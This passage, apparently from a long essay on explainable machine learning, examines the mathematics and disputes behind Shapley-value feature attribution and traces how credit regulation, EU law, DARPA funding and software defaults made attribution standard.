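Suppose again that a and b are always equal, so half the applicants score 60 and the rest score 0. The lender's formula f and the simpler formula g = 60a agree on all of them. An applicant with a job and a home scores 30 points above the mean of 30, and this difference is the amount to be explained.

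Under marginal removal, an applicant known only to have a job gets a home record from a random applicant. The expected score under f is (60 + 10)/2 = 35. For someone known only to own a home, it is (60 + 20)/2 = 40. The job adds 5 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, an average of 12.5. The home adds 10 or 25, an average of 17.5. Under g, the home never changes the score, so the job gets all 30 points.

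Under conditional removal, knowing that an applicant has a job also reveals that they own a home. Either fact alone raises the expected score from 30 to 60, and the other then adds nothing. Each feature gets 15 points under both formulas.

| What happens to a missing feature | f: job, home | g: job, home |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 25, 35 | 60, 0 |
| Marginal, whole records from real applicants | 12.5, 17.5 | 30, 0 |
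| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 16.25, 21.25 | 30, 0 |
| Conditional | 15, 15 | 15, 15 |

The two marginal versions differ because one draws each feature separately, which creates applicants with only a job or only a home, even when computing the mean. This lowers the mean under f from 30 to 22.5. Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar example to distinguish the version by Datta, Sen and Zick from one that draws whole records.

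All the numbers in the table are Shapley values. Conditional removal credits the home in a model that ignores it, but this does not violate the null player axiom. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the game, not the model. In the conditional game, knowing about the home changes the expected score, so the home is not a null player.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing with a real model, a regression fitted to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave credit to all seven of the others.

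Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional values are very sensitive to the data. If no two patients share a measurement, any one measurement identifies the patient. Whichever measurement comes first then gets all the credit, so all ten get the same attribution after averaging over orders. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements would cause this. Treating similar patients as matches reduces the problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide how similar the patients should be.

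### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real circumstances from the values someone enters into a program. Getting a job may help a person buy a home, but changing the job entry in the program's input does not change the home entry. Marginal removal therefore measures how the program responds to its inputs. Lundberg and Lee had used it only to approximate conditional removal. Janzing and colleagues think it was the right choice, and they want to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

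The main objection, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues, is that marginal removal tests the model on impossible cases. Real decisions alone can't distinguish f from g, but their marginal explanations differ because the formulas give different scores to imaginary applicants with only a job or only a home. Janzing and colleagues' argument still applies, because the two programs would respond differently if someone entered such an applicant, though how much this matters depends on whether anyone ever will enter one.

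The dispute affects checks for discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional removal may make a model appear to use a protected feature when it does not. Chen and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because a model can depend indirectly on an excluded feature through others that correlate with it. They trained a linear model without body mass index to predict death within five years, using data from 25,535 people in an American health survey. Marginal removal gave body mass index no credit, while conditional removal gave it some and reduced the credit of the other features.

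They add that an analyst could find such stand-ins by checking correlations directly. That seems safer, because a conditional attribution alone doesn't show whether the model uses the feature or only something related to it.

Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, but they prefer marginal removal for most explanations of models. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the game-theoretic problem that Shapley values solve does not match the purposes for which people propose to use them. They caution against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues answer that having two versions is not a flaw if each suits a different task. This is a good defence of using Shapley values, but anyone who accepts it must give up the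 claim that the axioms select one method.

For biological discovery, Chen and colleagues also used marginal removal to explain an elastic net, a form of regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. This recovered the relevant genes about as well as conditional removal did with a regression that selects only a few genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

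The user's goals can also determine what a prediction is compared with. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused applicant may want a baseline with the same age, so that age, which they can't change, gets no credit. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, builds such preferences into the Shapley calculation and adds a new axiom. In one example, two people with identical medical records want to reduce their risk of diabetes, but one does not want to eat less carbohydrate and the other does not want to eat less fat, so they get different attributions for the same prediction.

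*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of game as "a source of controversy" and compares both versions on US census data.

### What an attribution says about changes

Even if everyone agrees on a game, a refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring this from a positive attribution for income can be no better than guessing for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

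In the simplest case, the score depends only on income. If the applicant scores 60 and the average is 30, completeness gives income an attribution of 30, whether a small raise would increase or reduce the score. The attribution depends only on the applicant's score and the average. A programmer could therefore produce any attribution by changing the scores of people with very different incomes, without changing the scores for incomes near the applicant's.

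With more features, the proof uses models that still depend on only one of them near the case in question. Linearity makes this feature's attribution the same as if it were the only feature. Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with any combination of attribution and local behaviour.

They express the result as a limit on tests. Suppose a test uses only the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would increase the output. Its sensitivity is how reliably it detects one kind of model, and its specificity is how reliably it recognises the other, each measured on the least favourable model. Then

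specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no attribution-based test can beat that trade-off. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the models are flexible enough to change their behaviour there. Neural networks usually are, but linear models are not, and attributions for linear models are reliable.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary trained models mislead users. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training might produce models with more helpful structure, so they also studied an average case, using simple curves of the form axⁿ − x with a random value of a. Under their conditions, the attribution had the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of the curves.

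They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they varied individual features by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. Attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to useless for predicting the direction of the change, or whether the output was especially sensitive to the feature. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on the image datasets every method did little better than guessing.

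The experiments somewhat favour local methods, because their questions are about small changes, while SHAP compares a case with the whole population. But people do use Shapley values to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival.

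Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs many times and recording the outputs, although *Sum-of-Parts* says they offer no clear way forward. In one example with ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the sensitivities of interest with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for narrow questions.

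*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, presents a different theorem, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument applies to the lender whose two features are always equal. The models 60a and 60b are equally accurate, but a faithful ranking puts the job first for one and the home first for the other. A stable ranking keeps the same order for both models, and a complete ranking allows no ties.

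The preprint's preferred method uses an ensemble of models. For the models 60a and 60b, averaging the marginal attributions gives 15 for each feature, the same as conditional removal. The preprint's proof has passed a computer check, which guards against errors in logic but doesn't establish that users need all three properties. A lender with only one model in use may not care whether the ranking would change after retraining.

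### When the deciding feature gets zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva went further in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) by looking for models in which a feature clearly determines a prediction but gets no credit. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

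| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain has both features at 1. Feature 1 guarantees the output, since changing feature 2 makes no difference. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 has a value of 0.25. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional removal give the same values, and the choice between them can't explain this mismatch.

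Feature 1 gets zero because its attribution is the average of two effects that cancel. Learning its value first raises the expected output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after feature 2 lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. This is consistent with Shapley's axioms, which give zero to an unused feature but don't require a feature with zero to be unused. The example is therefore strong evidence against reading zero as "irrelevant", as the cancer-trial study did, but weaker evidence against using the method only to divide the output's difference from the average among the features.

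Another limitation is that the critics design their examples to fail. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes choosing a decision tree's outputs so that the influential features get scores of exactly zero. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) partly answers this objection with functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. It proves that, for every even number of features from four upwards, there is such a function for which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not. The failure therefore does not require specially chosen output values, but the proof does not show how often it occurs in models people use.

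Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the game with one based on logic. One simple version assigns 1 to any set of features whose values guarantee the prediction and 0 to every other set. In their example, feature 1 then gets all the credit and feature 2 gets none. For the lender's applicant, the job and the home would each get half the credit, because only the two together guarantee a score of 60. This shows which features guarantee the score, but it no longer shows that the home adds more points than the job.

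## How law, research funding and software made attribution the default

By the time researchers were arguing over Shapley's axioms, American lenders had for about forty years been sending refused applicants a short list of the factors behind the decision. The practice came from points-based credit scoring and a law against discrimination. Later laws, a military research programme and free software may have helped attribution spread, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

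### Scorecards

In his comment on Breiman, Bruce Hoadley described how engineers at the credit scoring firm Fair, Isaac built scores in the 1960s and 1970s. His simplified example starts with 24 numbers, a customer's monthly bills and payments over the past year. The aim is to predict whether the customer will avoid severe arrears for the next six months. The engineers worked in four steps:

1. They turned the 24 numbers into "characteristics" that a person could understand, such as how many times in the last six months the customer was more than two months behind. There could be thousands of these, which they cut to about 100.
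2. They divided the customers into about ten segments, using what amounted to a small decision tree built by hand.
3. Within each segment, they cut every characteristic into about ten ranges, which they called attributes.
4. They gave each attribute a number of points. A customer's score was the sum of the points.

This makes room for 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 separate point values. The engineers chose them to maximise the "divergence" between customers who paid and customers who didn't:

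divergence = 2 × (difference between the two groups' mean scores)² / (sum of the two groups' variances)

If good payers average 220 points and bad payers 180, and the standard deviation in each group is 20, the divergence is 2 × 1,600 / 800 = 4. The engineers cared about how well the score worked on a test sample. They didn't test whether any of the points were statistically significant or claim that the formula was correct.

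The engineers did accept some limits on the formula, which Hoadley attributes to client demand, legal considerations and the need for scores to keep working over time. For example, a score had to fall as certain kinds of late payment increased. The engineers also adjusted the influence of some characteristics to make up for known weaknesses in the data. Hoadley adds that the firm sometimes couldn't use a scorecard until lawyers and regulators had approved it, and that this approval required "super interpretability".

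This is direct testimony that law and customers influenced the form of the models. The models may have lost little accuracy as a result. On one dataset, Hoadley's large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. It also beat a smaller, more traditional scorecard on samples taken one, two and three years later.

A scorecard adds up points, so anyone who has it can see what each characteristic contributed to a customer's score and can explain a refusal with little more than subtraction.

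### Reasons for refusal

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the act to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected the right to reasons to discourage discrimination. It also wanted applicants to learn what was wrong with their credit standing, such as a recent change of job or too much debt.

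The Federal Reserve implemented the act through Regulation B, which requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, generally limits the key factors listed with a consumer's credit score to four.

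Lenders express these reasons as reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "too many recent applications for credit". The commentary does not require a particular method of choosing them but describes two that comply. A lender can find the characteristics on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

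Suppose a lender requires 150 points and an applicant has 100. The next table shows the points lost measured in two ways, from the maximum for each characteristic and from the average for all applicants.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Maximum | Average | Lost from maximum | Lost from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 60 | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 70 | 38 | 50 | 18 |
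| Share of credit limit used | 15 | 50 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Recent applications | 35 | 40 | 33 | 5 | −2 |
| Total | 100 | 220 | 163 | 120 | 63 |

When points are measured from the maximum, the main reason for the refusal is that the applicant's oldest account is too new. That reason drops to third, behind the share of the credit limit used and late payments, when points are measured from the average. Most applicants lose a lot of points on account age, so it explains little of why this one scored worse than the others. The results of the commentary's method therefore depend on the choice of baseline, as they do in later attribution methods.

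The last column is a feature attribution. Its entries sum to the difference between the average score and the applicant's score. Because the points add up, the entries are also the Shapley values for marginal removal with the signs reversed. This resemblance doesn't show that one method came from the other, since Lundberg and Lee reached the same arithmetic from LIME and game theory, and their paper doesn't discuss credit regulation.

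The calculation is less complete when a lender scores segments of applicants separately. For example, a lender might put everyone with a past bankruptcy in a segment where scores are generally lower. Comparing an applicant with that segment's averages would never give bankruptcy as a reason, even though it determined which scorecard the lender used. A comparison with all applicants would also have to account for the choice of segment.

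For a model that doesn't add up points, an attribution method can supply the ranking that Regulation B requires, but not every method is suitable. Under the commentary, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Conditional removal can credit a feature that the model never uses, and a lender that reported such a feature as a reason would be giving a false one. Marginal removal avoids this particular mistake.

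The link between lending and attribution research is better documented after 2016. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019), by researchers at the credit software firm Zest, extended integrated gradients to the mixed models that lenders wanted to use. The same year, Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen, who had helped invent the method behind the transparency reports, worked with Bank of England staff on *Machine learning explainability in finance*, which applied that method to predictions of mortgage default.

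### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders using complex models must still give specific reasons, even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises this as meaning that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

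The circular also mentioned attribution and related methods in a footnote. It warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models. The footnote neither endorsed nor ruled out SHAP. A lender using exact Shapley values for a tree model could argue that it had calculated them correctly, but would still have to show that they identified the actual reasons for a refusal.

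Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons, and some lenders treated the list as complete. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said they could not tick the nearest reason on the list if it did not describe the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The lender could break the rule by describing the feature too vaguely, even though an attribution method would have identified it correctly.

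The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center, a group that supports consumers' lawyers, counts 67 documents in that withdrawal. Its guide, NCLC (2025), explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

The duty to give reasons survived the withdrawal because it comes from the act and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list refusal notices among the core changes. The largest change removes liability for disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group. This affects a different use of attribution, the search for features that stand in for race or sex. Under the new rule, a lender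 breaks the law by using such a feature only if it designed or applied the feature intending to favour or harm people because of their race or sex.

An attribution can show that a model relies on a stand-in but not why the lender included it, so Regulation B now gives lenders less reason to look for such features. They still have some reason, because the change, effective from 21 July 2026, doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* points out that mortgage lenders can therefore still face disparate impact claims. The rule may also be overturned. Two civil society groups challenged it in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

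Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires another kind of explanation. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions about customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

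A list of four reasons wouldn't meet Colorado's requirement to show the data, because the mistake might be in a feature the list leaves out. But a customer given several hundred entries might not know which ones to check, and an attribution would help them choose.

### The European right to an explanation

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. It gives people rights over fully automated decisions, including access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The machine learning researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in a 2016 paper, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, that the regulation would create a right to an explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the features relate to the predictions, so that a person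 could find out which features played the largest part. That is close to feature attribution, although the regulation never mentions features or weights.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They pointed out that the words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, part of the law's non-binding introduction. In their view, the binding articles require only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that someone who wants to contest a decision needs to understand it.

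The courts took eight years to settle this. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an agency's score now counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to its client. But the ruling did not determine how much the agency had to explain.

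The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. When she asked why, the credit agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her, but the information it sent her indicated very good credit.

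An expert for the Vienna court thought she should get the data behind each factor, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. Together these would have been close to a scorecard. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the law entitled her to this sort of detail, including whether she had to be told how each input influenced her rating.

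The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, and they didn't adopt the question's wording about the influence of each input.

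The toy lender shows how this differs from an attribution. Suppose it requires 50 points, and an applicant with neither a steady job nor a home scores 0. Measured from the mean score of 22.5, the Shapley values are −8.75 for the lack of a job and −13.75 for the lack of a home. The lender could use these values to give a reason code ("does not own a home"), but the applicant could not learn from them what would have changed the result.

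| Change to the applicant's file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Refused |
| Steady job | 10 | Refused |
| Home | 20 | Refused |
| Steady job and home | 60 | Approved |

Buying a home would not have been enough on its own, even though the attribution gives it as the main reason. A reader can answer the question the judges suggested from the table, but not from the two Shapley values. The judges did not require this form of explanation, so a national court might also accept an attribution with a plain description of the procedure. A surrogate model that fitted badly near the applicant would be harder to defend, because the explanation has to describe what the company actually did.

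In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. The judgment does not cite their article, so it provides no evidence that the article influenced the court.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court said that a company making this claim must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that national law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An attribution might appeal to such a company because it reveals something about the model without disclosing the formula. But a competitor with enough attributions for different people could work out a good part of a simple scorecard.

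### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. A person has this right if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right also covers cases where a member of staff makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

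An attribution could help with the second part. If the score determined the decision, the features with the largest attributions are plausible candidates for the decision's main elements. But an attribution can't explain the system's role. A bank would have to say whether a loan officer saw the score, could overrule it, and considered anything else.

The date of application is somewhat unclear. The annotated text of *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the act's original general date. The EU then amended the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The amended *Article 113* keeps the same general date but lists exceptions. Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so on a literal reading the right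 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The right covers only high-risk systems, though, and the sections that classify systems as high-risk and regulate them are among the exceptions. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists assessing creditworthiness among these uses. A lender could therefore argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk before then, and that nobody can yet invoke Article 86 against it. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the legislators would have postponed it by name if they had wanted to.

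Law firms have not cleared this up. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists transparency rules and enforcement among the changes that took effect in August but does not mention the right to an explanation in Article 86. The safest reading is that the article formally applies from 2 August 2026 but may have little practical effect on lending until 2 December 2027. Either way, it came too late to explain why attribution became common.

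### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015, invited proposals in 2016, and ran the programme from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to produce understandable models without giving up much accuracy, and to help users decide when to trust them. The intended users were analysts who sift through images and video, and soldiers who work with autonomous machines.

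In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), David Aha and David Gunning, who started the programme, described three strategies that DARPA wanted to try. Researchers could change neural networks so that they learned features people could understand, use models with a more readable structure, or experiment on a black box to infer a simpler model of it. Gunning and Aha gave LIME as an example of the third. Eleven teams built systems, and a separate group studied the psychology of explanation.

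Some of the money went to attribution, including RISE, a method for images that Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko published in 2018. RISE covers random parts of a photograph, runs the network, and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel's score is the average output for the class when that pixel is visible. The programme also funded other kinds of explanation. Its teams worked on robots that explain how they open medicine bottles and on software that explains its moves in a strategy game.

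In their retrospective, *DARPA's explainable AI program* (2021), Gunning and three colleagues reported that the teams' user studies had involved about 12,700 participants, most of them unsupervised workers on sites such as Mechanical Turk. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but preference is weak evidence of benefit. Explanations improved performance when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and were particularly useful when the AI was wrong. They could also hurt performance by giving users too much to think about. Gunning and his colleagues concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations.

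DARPA paid for research and helped make "XAI" a familiar label, but the evidence that it made attribution the default is much weaker. LIME came out before the programme began, and its acknowledgements list naval research grants and a research centre that DARPA jointly sponsored under another scheme. Lundberg and Lee thanked the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society. Molnar and colleagues date the field's take-off to about 2015, also before the programme began. DARPA may have been responding to a concern about neural networks that others already shared.

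### Scores that came with the software

Software is a more direct explanation, because a program's default settings determine what a busy analyst sees. Andy Liaw and Matthew Wiener introduced the R package *randomForest* in 2002, based on Breiman and Cutler's code. When a user trains a forest, the package computes Gini importance automatically but computes permutation importance only if the user turns it on.

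Scikit-learn, the most widely used general machine learning library in Python, similarly stores Gini importance for its forests under the plain name "feature importances". In 2007 Carolin Strobl and colleagues had shown in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that this score favours features with many possible values, even when every feature is irrelevant. Scikit-learn added a general function for permutation importance only at the end of 2019. Its documentation now demonstrates the bias using data on Titanic passengers. When a column of random numbers is added to the data, Gini importance ranks it among the most important features for predicting who survived, while permutation importance on held-out passengers puts it near zero.

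Gini importance thus became a default without having been shown to be better than the alternatives. It takes almost no extra computation, since the program already calculates the gain from each split while growing the trees.

| Year | Software | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | *randomForest* | Gini importance by default, permutation importance on request |
| 2016 | *lime* | Local surrogate models for tables, text and images |
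| 2017 | *shap* | Shapley values for any model, with ready-made plots |
| 2019 | Google Cloud's Explainable AI | Integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values |
| 2019 | Scikit-learn 0.22 | Permutation importance for any model |
| 2020 | Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Kernel SHAP |

The inventors of LIME and SHAP released free packages for their methods, and an analyst could apply either to an existing model without changing it. XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for boosted trees, also built in SHAP's exact calculation for trees, so their users could get Shapley values by changing one option in the prediction command. When cloud companies started to sell explanation as a service, they used the same methods, and their manuals name the methods and cite the papers.

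Textbooks probably also made attribution methods easier to adopt, though nobody has measured how many people chose a method because of a textbook. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001), by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, taught many students about importance scores and partial dependence plots. Christoph Molnar's free online book *Interpretable Machine Learning* (first edition 2019) explained permutation importance, LIME and SHAP side by side, including their weaknesses.

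### What people did with them

Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common way to compute it. In most organisations, engineers used the results to find faults in the model, and the people the model affected did not see them. The sample was small and not random, so it can't show how common any practice was across industry. But the engineers' use of explanations suggests that the law alone did not create the demand, since a legal right to an explanation belongs to the people a model affects.

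In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use interpretability tools. They took US census data on income and added faults that data scientists meet in practice. In one case, they replaced some people's ages with the average age, 38. Eleven data scientists then explored a model of the data using either SHAP or a tool for additive models, and another 197 answered a survey about similar output. Few participants could describe the plots accurately, and many trusted the tools too much. Some believed what a tool displayed because it was a well-known public package. Participants had similar trouble with the additive model, which needs no after-the-fact attribution, so the problem wasn't limited to SHAP.

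For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said that attribution methods gave them conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, what order they came in and whether their effects were positive or negative. When shown pairs of conflicting explanations, many practitioners fell back on a favourite method or had no way to decide.

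SHAP was often the favourite. A method can become the default without a statute or manual requiring it, because once colleagues, clients and auditors recognise a plot, an analyst who uses another method has to justify the choice.

In the 2024 British survey, most of the financial firms that used AI used SHAP. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood their AI, and 46% said they partly understood it, often because another company had supplied the AI. The survey doesn't connect these results, so it can't show whether SHAP improved firms' understanding. It also doesn't show whether firms adopted SHAP because of regulation or because it came with their software.

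SHAP and permutation importance were still popular enough in 2026 for Cickovic and Serafino to include both in their test. Some newer software makes the choices behind a score more visible. Users of the R package *xplainfi*, unlike users of *randomForest*, have to think about how a feature is removed before they get a score.

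## Whether the methods could have taken other forms

Feature attribution may have become standard because it is the natural way to explain a model, or because of historical accidents. Philosophers of science have debated this kind of question since the late 1990s. They call a result inevitable if any successful inquiry into the same subject would have reached it, and contingent if an inquiry could have succeeded without reaching it.

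### Contingency and inevitability

In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), the philosopher Ian Hacking set out the case for each answer and deliberately left the question open. Katherina Kinzel's *State of the field* describes the two thinkers he used to represent the opposing views. Andrew Pickering, who wrote a history of particle physics, argued that physics after 1945 could have been just as successful without quarks. The physicist Steven Weinberg believed that physicists would eventually reach the same final theory whatever culture they started from. Hacking rated himself 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly for inevitability) to 5 (strongly for contingency).

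In *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, Martin (2013) doubts that a single scale from contingent to inevitable is enough. He separates claims by which element of a science could have differed, how it could have differed, and what it depended on. In *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, Aylward likewise denies that anyone has to take a side about science as a whole.

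Another philosopher, Léna Soler, thinks the dispute is serious only if the alternative is incompatible with what scientists actually accepted. Different explanations of a model are rarely incompatible. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant both that not owning a home contributed −21.25 points and that owning one would have changed the decision. Kinzel notes that scientific pluralists use a looser standard, under which alternative approaches can serve different aims and answer partly different questions. This standard suits attribution better, and under it the methods are contingent if another kind of explanation could have become the norm and served people well.

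Supporters of contingency and their critics both struggle to find evidence. The critics tell the supporters to "put up or shut up", meaning that they should produce a successful alternative or stop speculating. The supporters usually point to theories that scientists dropped early, and the critics answer that scientists dropped them for good reasons.

Supporters of inevitability have the opposite problem. They might claim that any serious investigator would have found the speed of light to be about 186,000 miles per second, but Ole Römer investigated it seriously in the seventeenth century and got about 140,000. They can reply that he would have found the modern value with modern instruments and no mistakes. Hacking objects that this is nearly empty, because it means only that people who do what modern physicists did will get the same answer.

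In *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, Kidd (2015) criticises belief in inevitability as a lack of humility about what people can know. Humility is a good reason to be cautious about imaginary histories, but it isn't evidence that a particular one could have happened.

### Numbers, removal rules and forms

The claim that feature attribution could have developed differently might be about the numbers the methods produce, the rule for removing features, or the use of feature scores as explanations. Someone can accept that a different baseline would have given different numbers and still think that any successful version of the field would have ended up scoring features.

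The attribution scores could have been different because they depend on the baseline. No theorem determines which baseline to use, so the choice depends on convention or on what the user wants to know.

There is also good evidence that the removal rule could have differed. Lundberg and Lee used marginal removal only to approximate the conditional version, and Janzing and colleagues later defended marginal removal on principle. If someone had found a fast, reliable way to compute the conditional version in 2017, the standard package might well have used that version.

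It is harder to tell whether researchers could have settled on something other than one number per feature.

### Breiman's part in the story

Leif Hancox-Li, at the bank Capital One, and Elizabeth Kumar, at the University of Utah, made a case for contingency in 2021. They drew on feminist philosophers of science, who argue that all investigators see the world from a social position and who distrust claims to a single neutral view. The historical part of Hancox-Li and Kumar's argument has four steps:

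1. Breiman's work for government clients taught him to value useful predictions over true accounts of how data arise.
2. He therefore based importance on predictive accuracy, and made the novel proposal of using it for something other than feature selection.
3. Efron's and Hoadley's objections show that importance could have developed along another path.
4. Breiman's views prevailed because of social factors, including those that gave him his standing in the discipline.

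They conclude that without these factors, researchers might discuss importance in a more pluralistic way. The claim is modest because they don't name a method that would have become standard instead.

The account of Breiman's values is plausible but incomplete, because he also wanted to learn about the process behind the data.

The claim of novelty is wrong if it covers statistics as a whole. Hoffman used relative weights in 1960 to describe how clinicians make judgments, and Kruskal's 1987 work on relative importance was partly about causes. Neither researcher was mainly trying to decide which features to drop. Breiman's measure was new in another way, because it worked on models with no coefficients to interpret.

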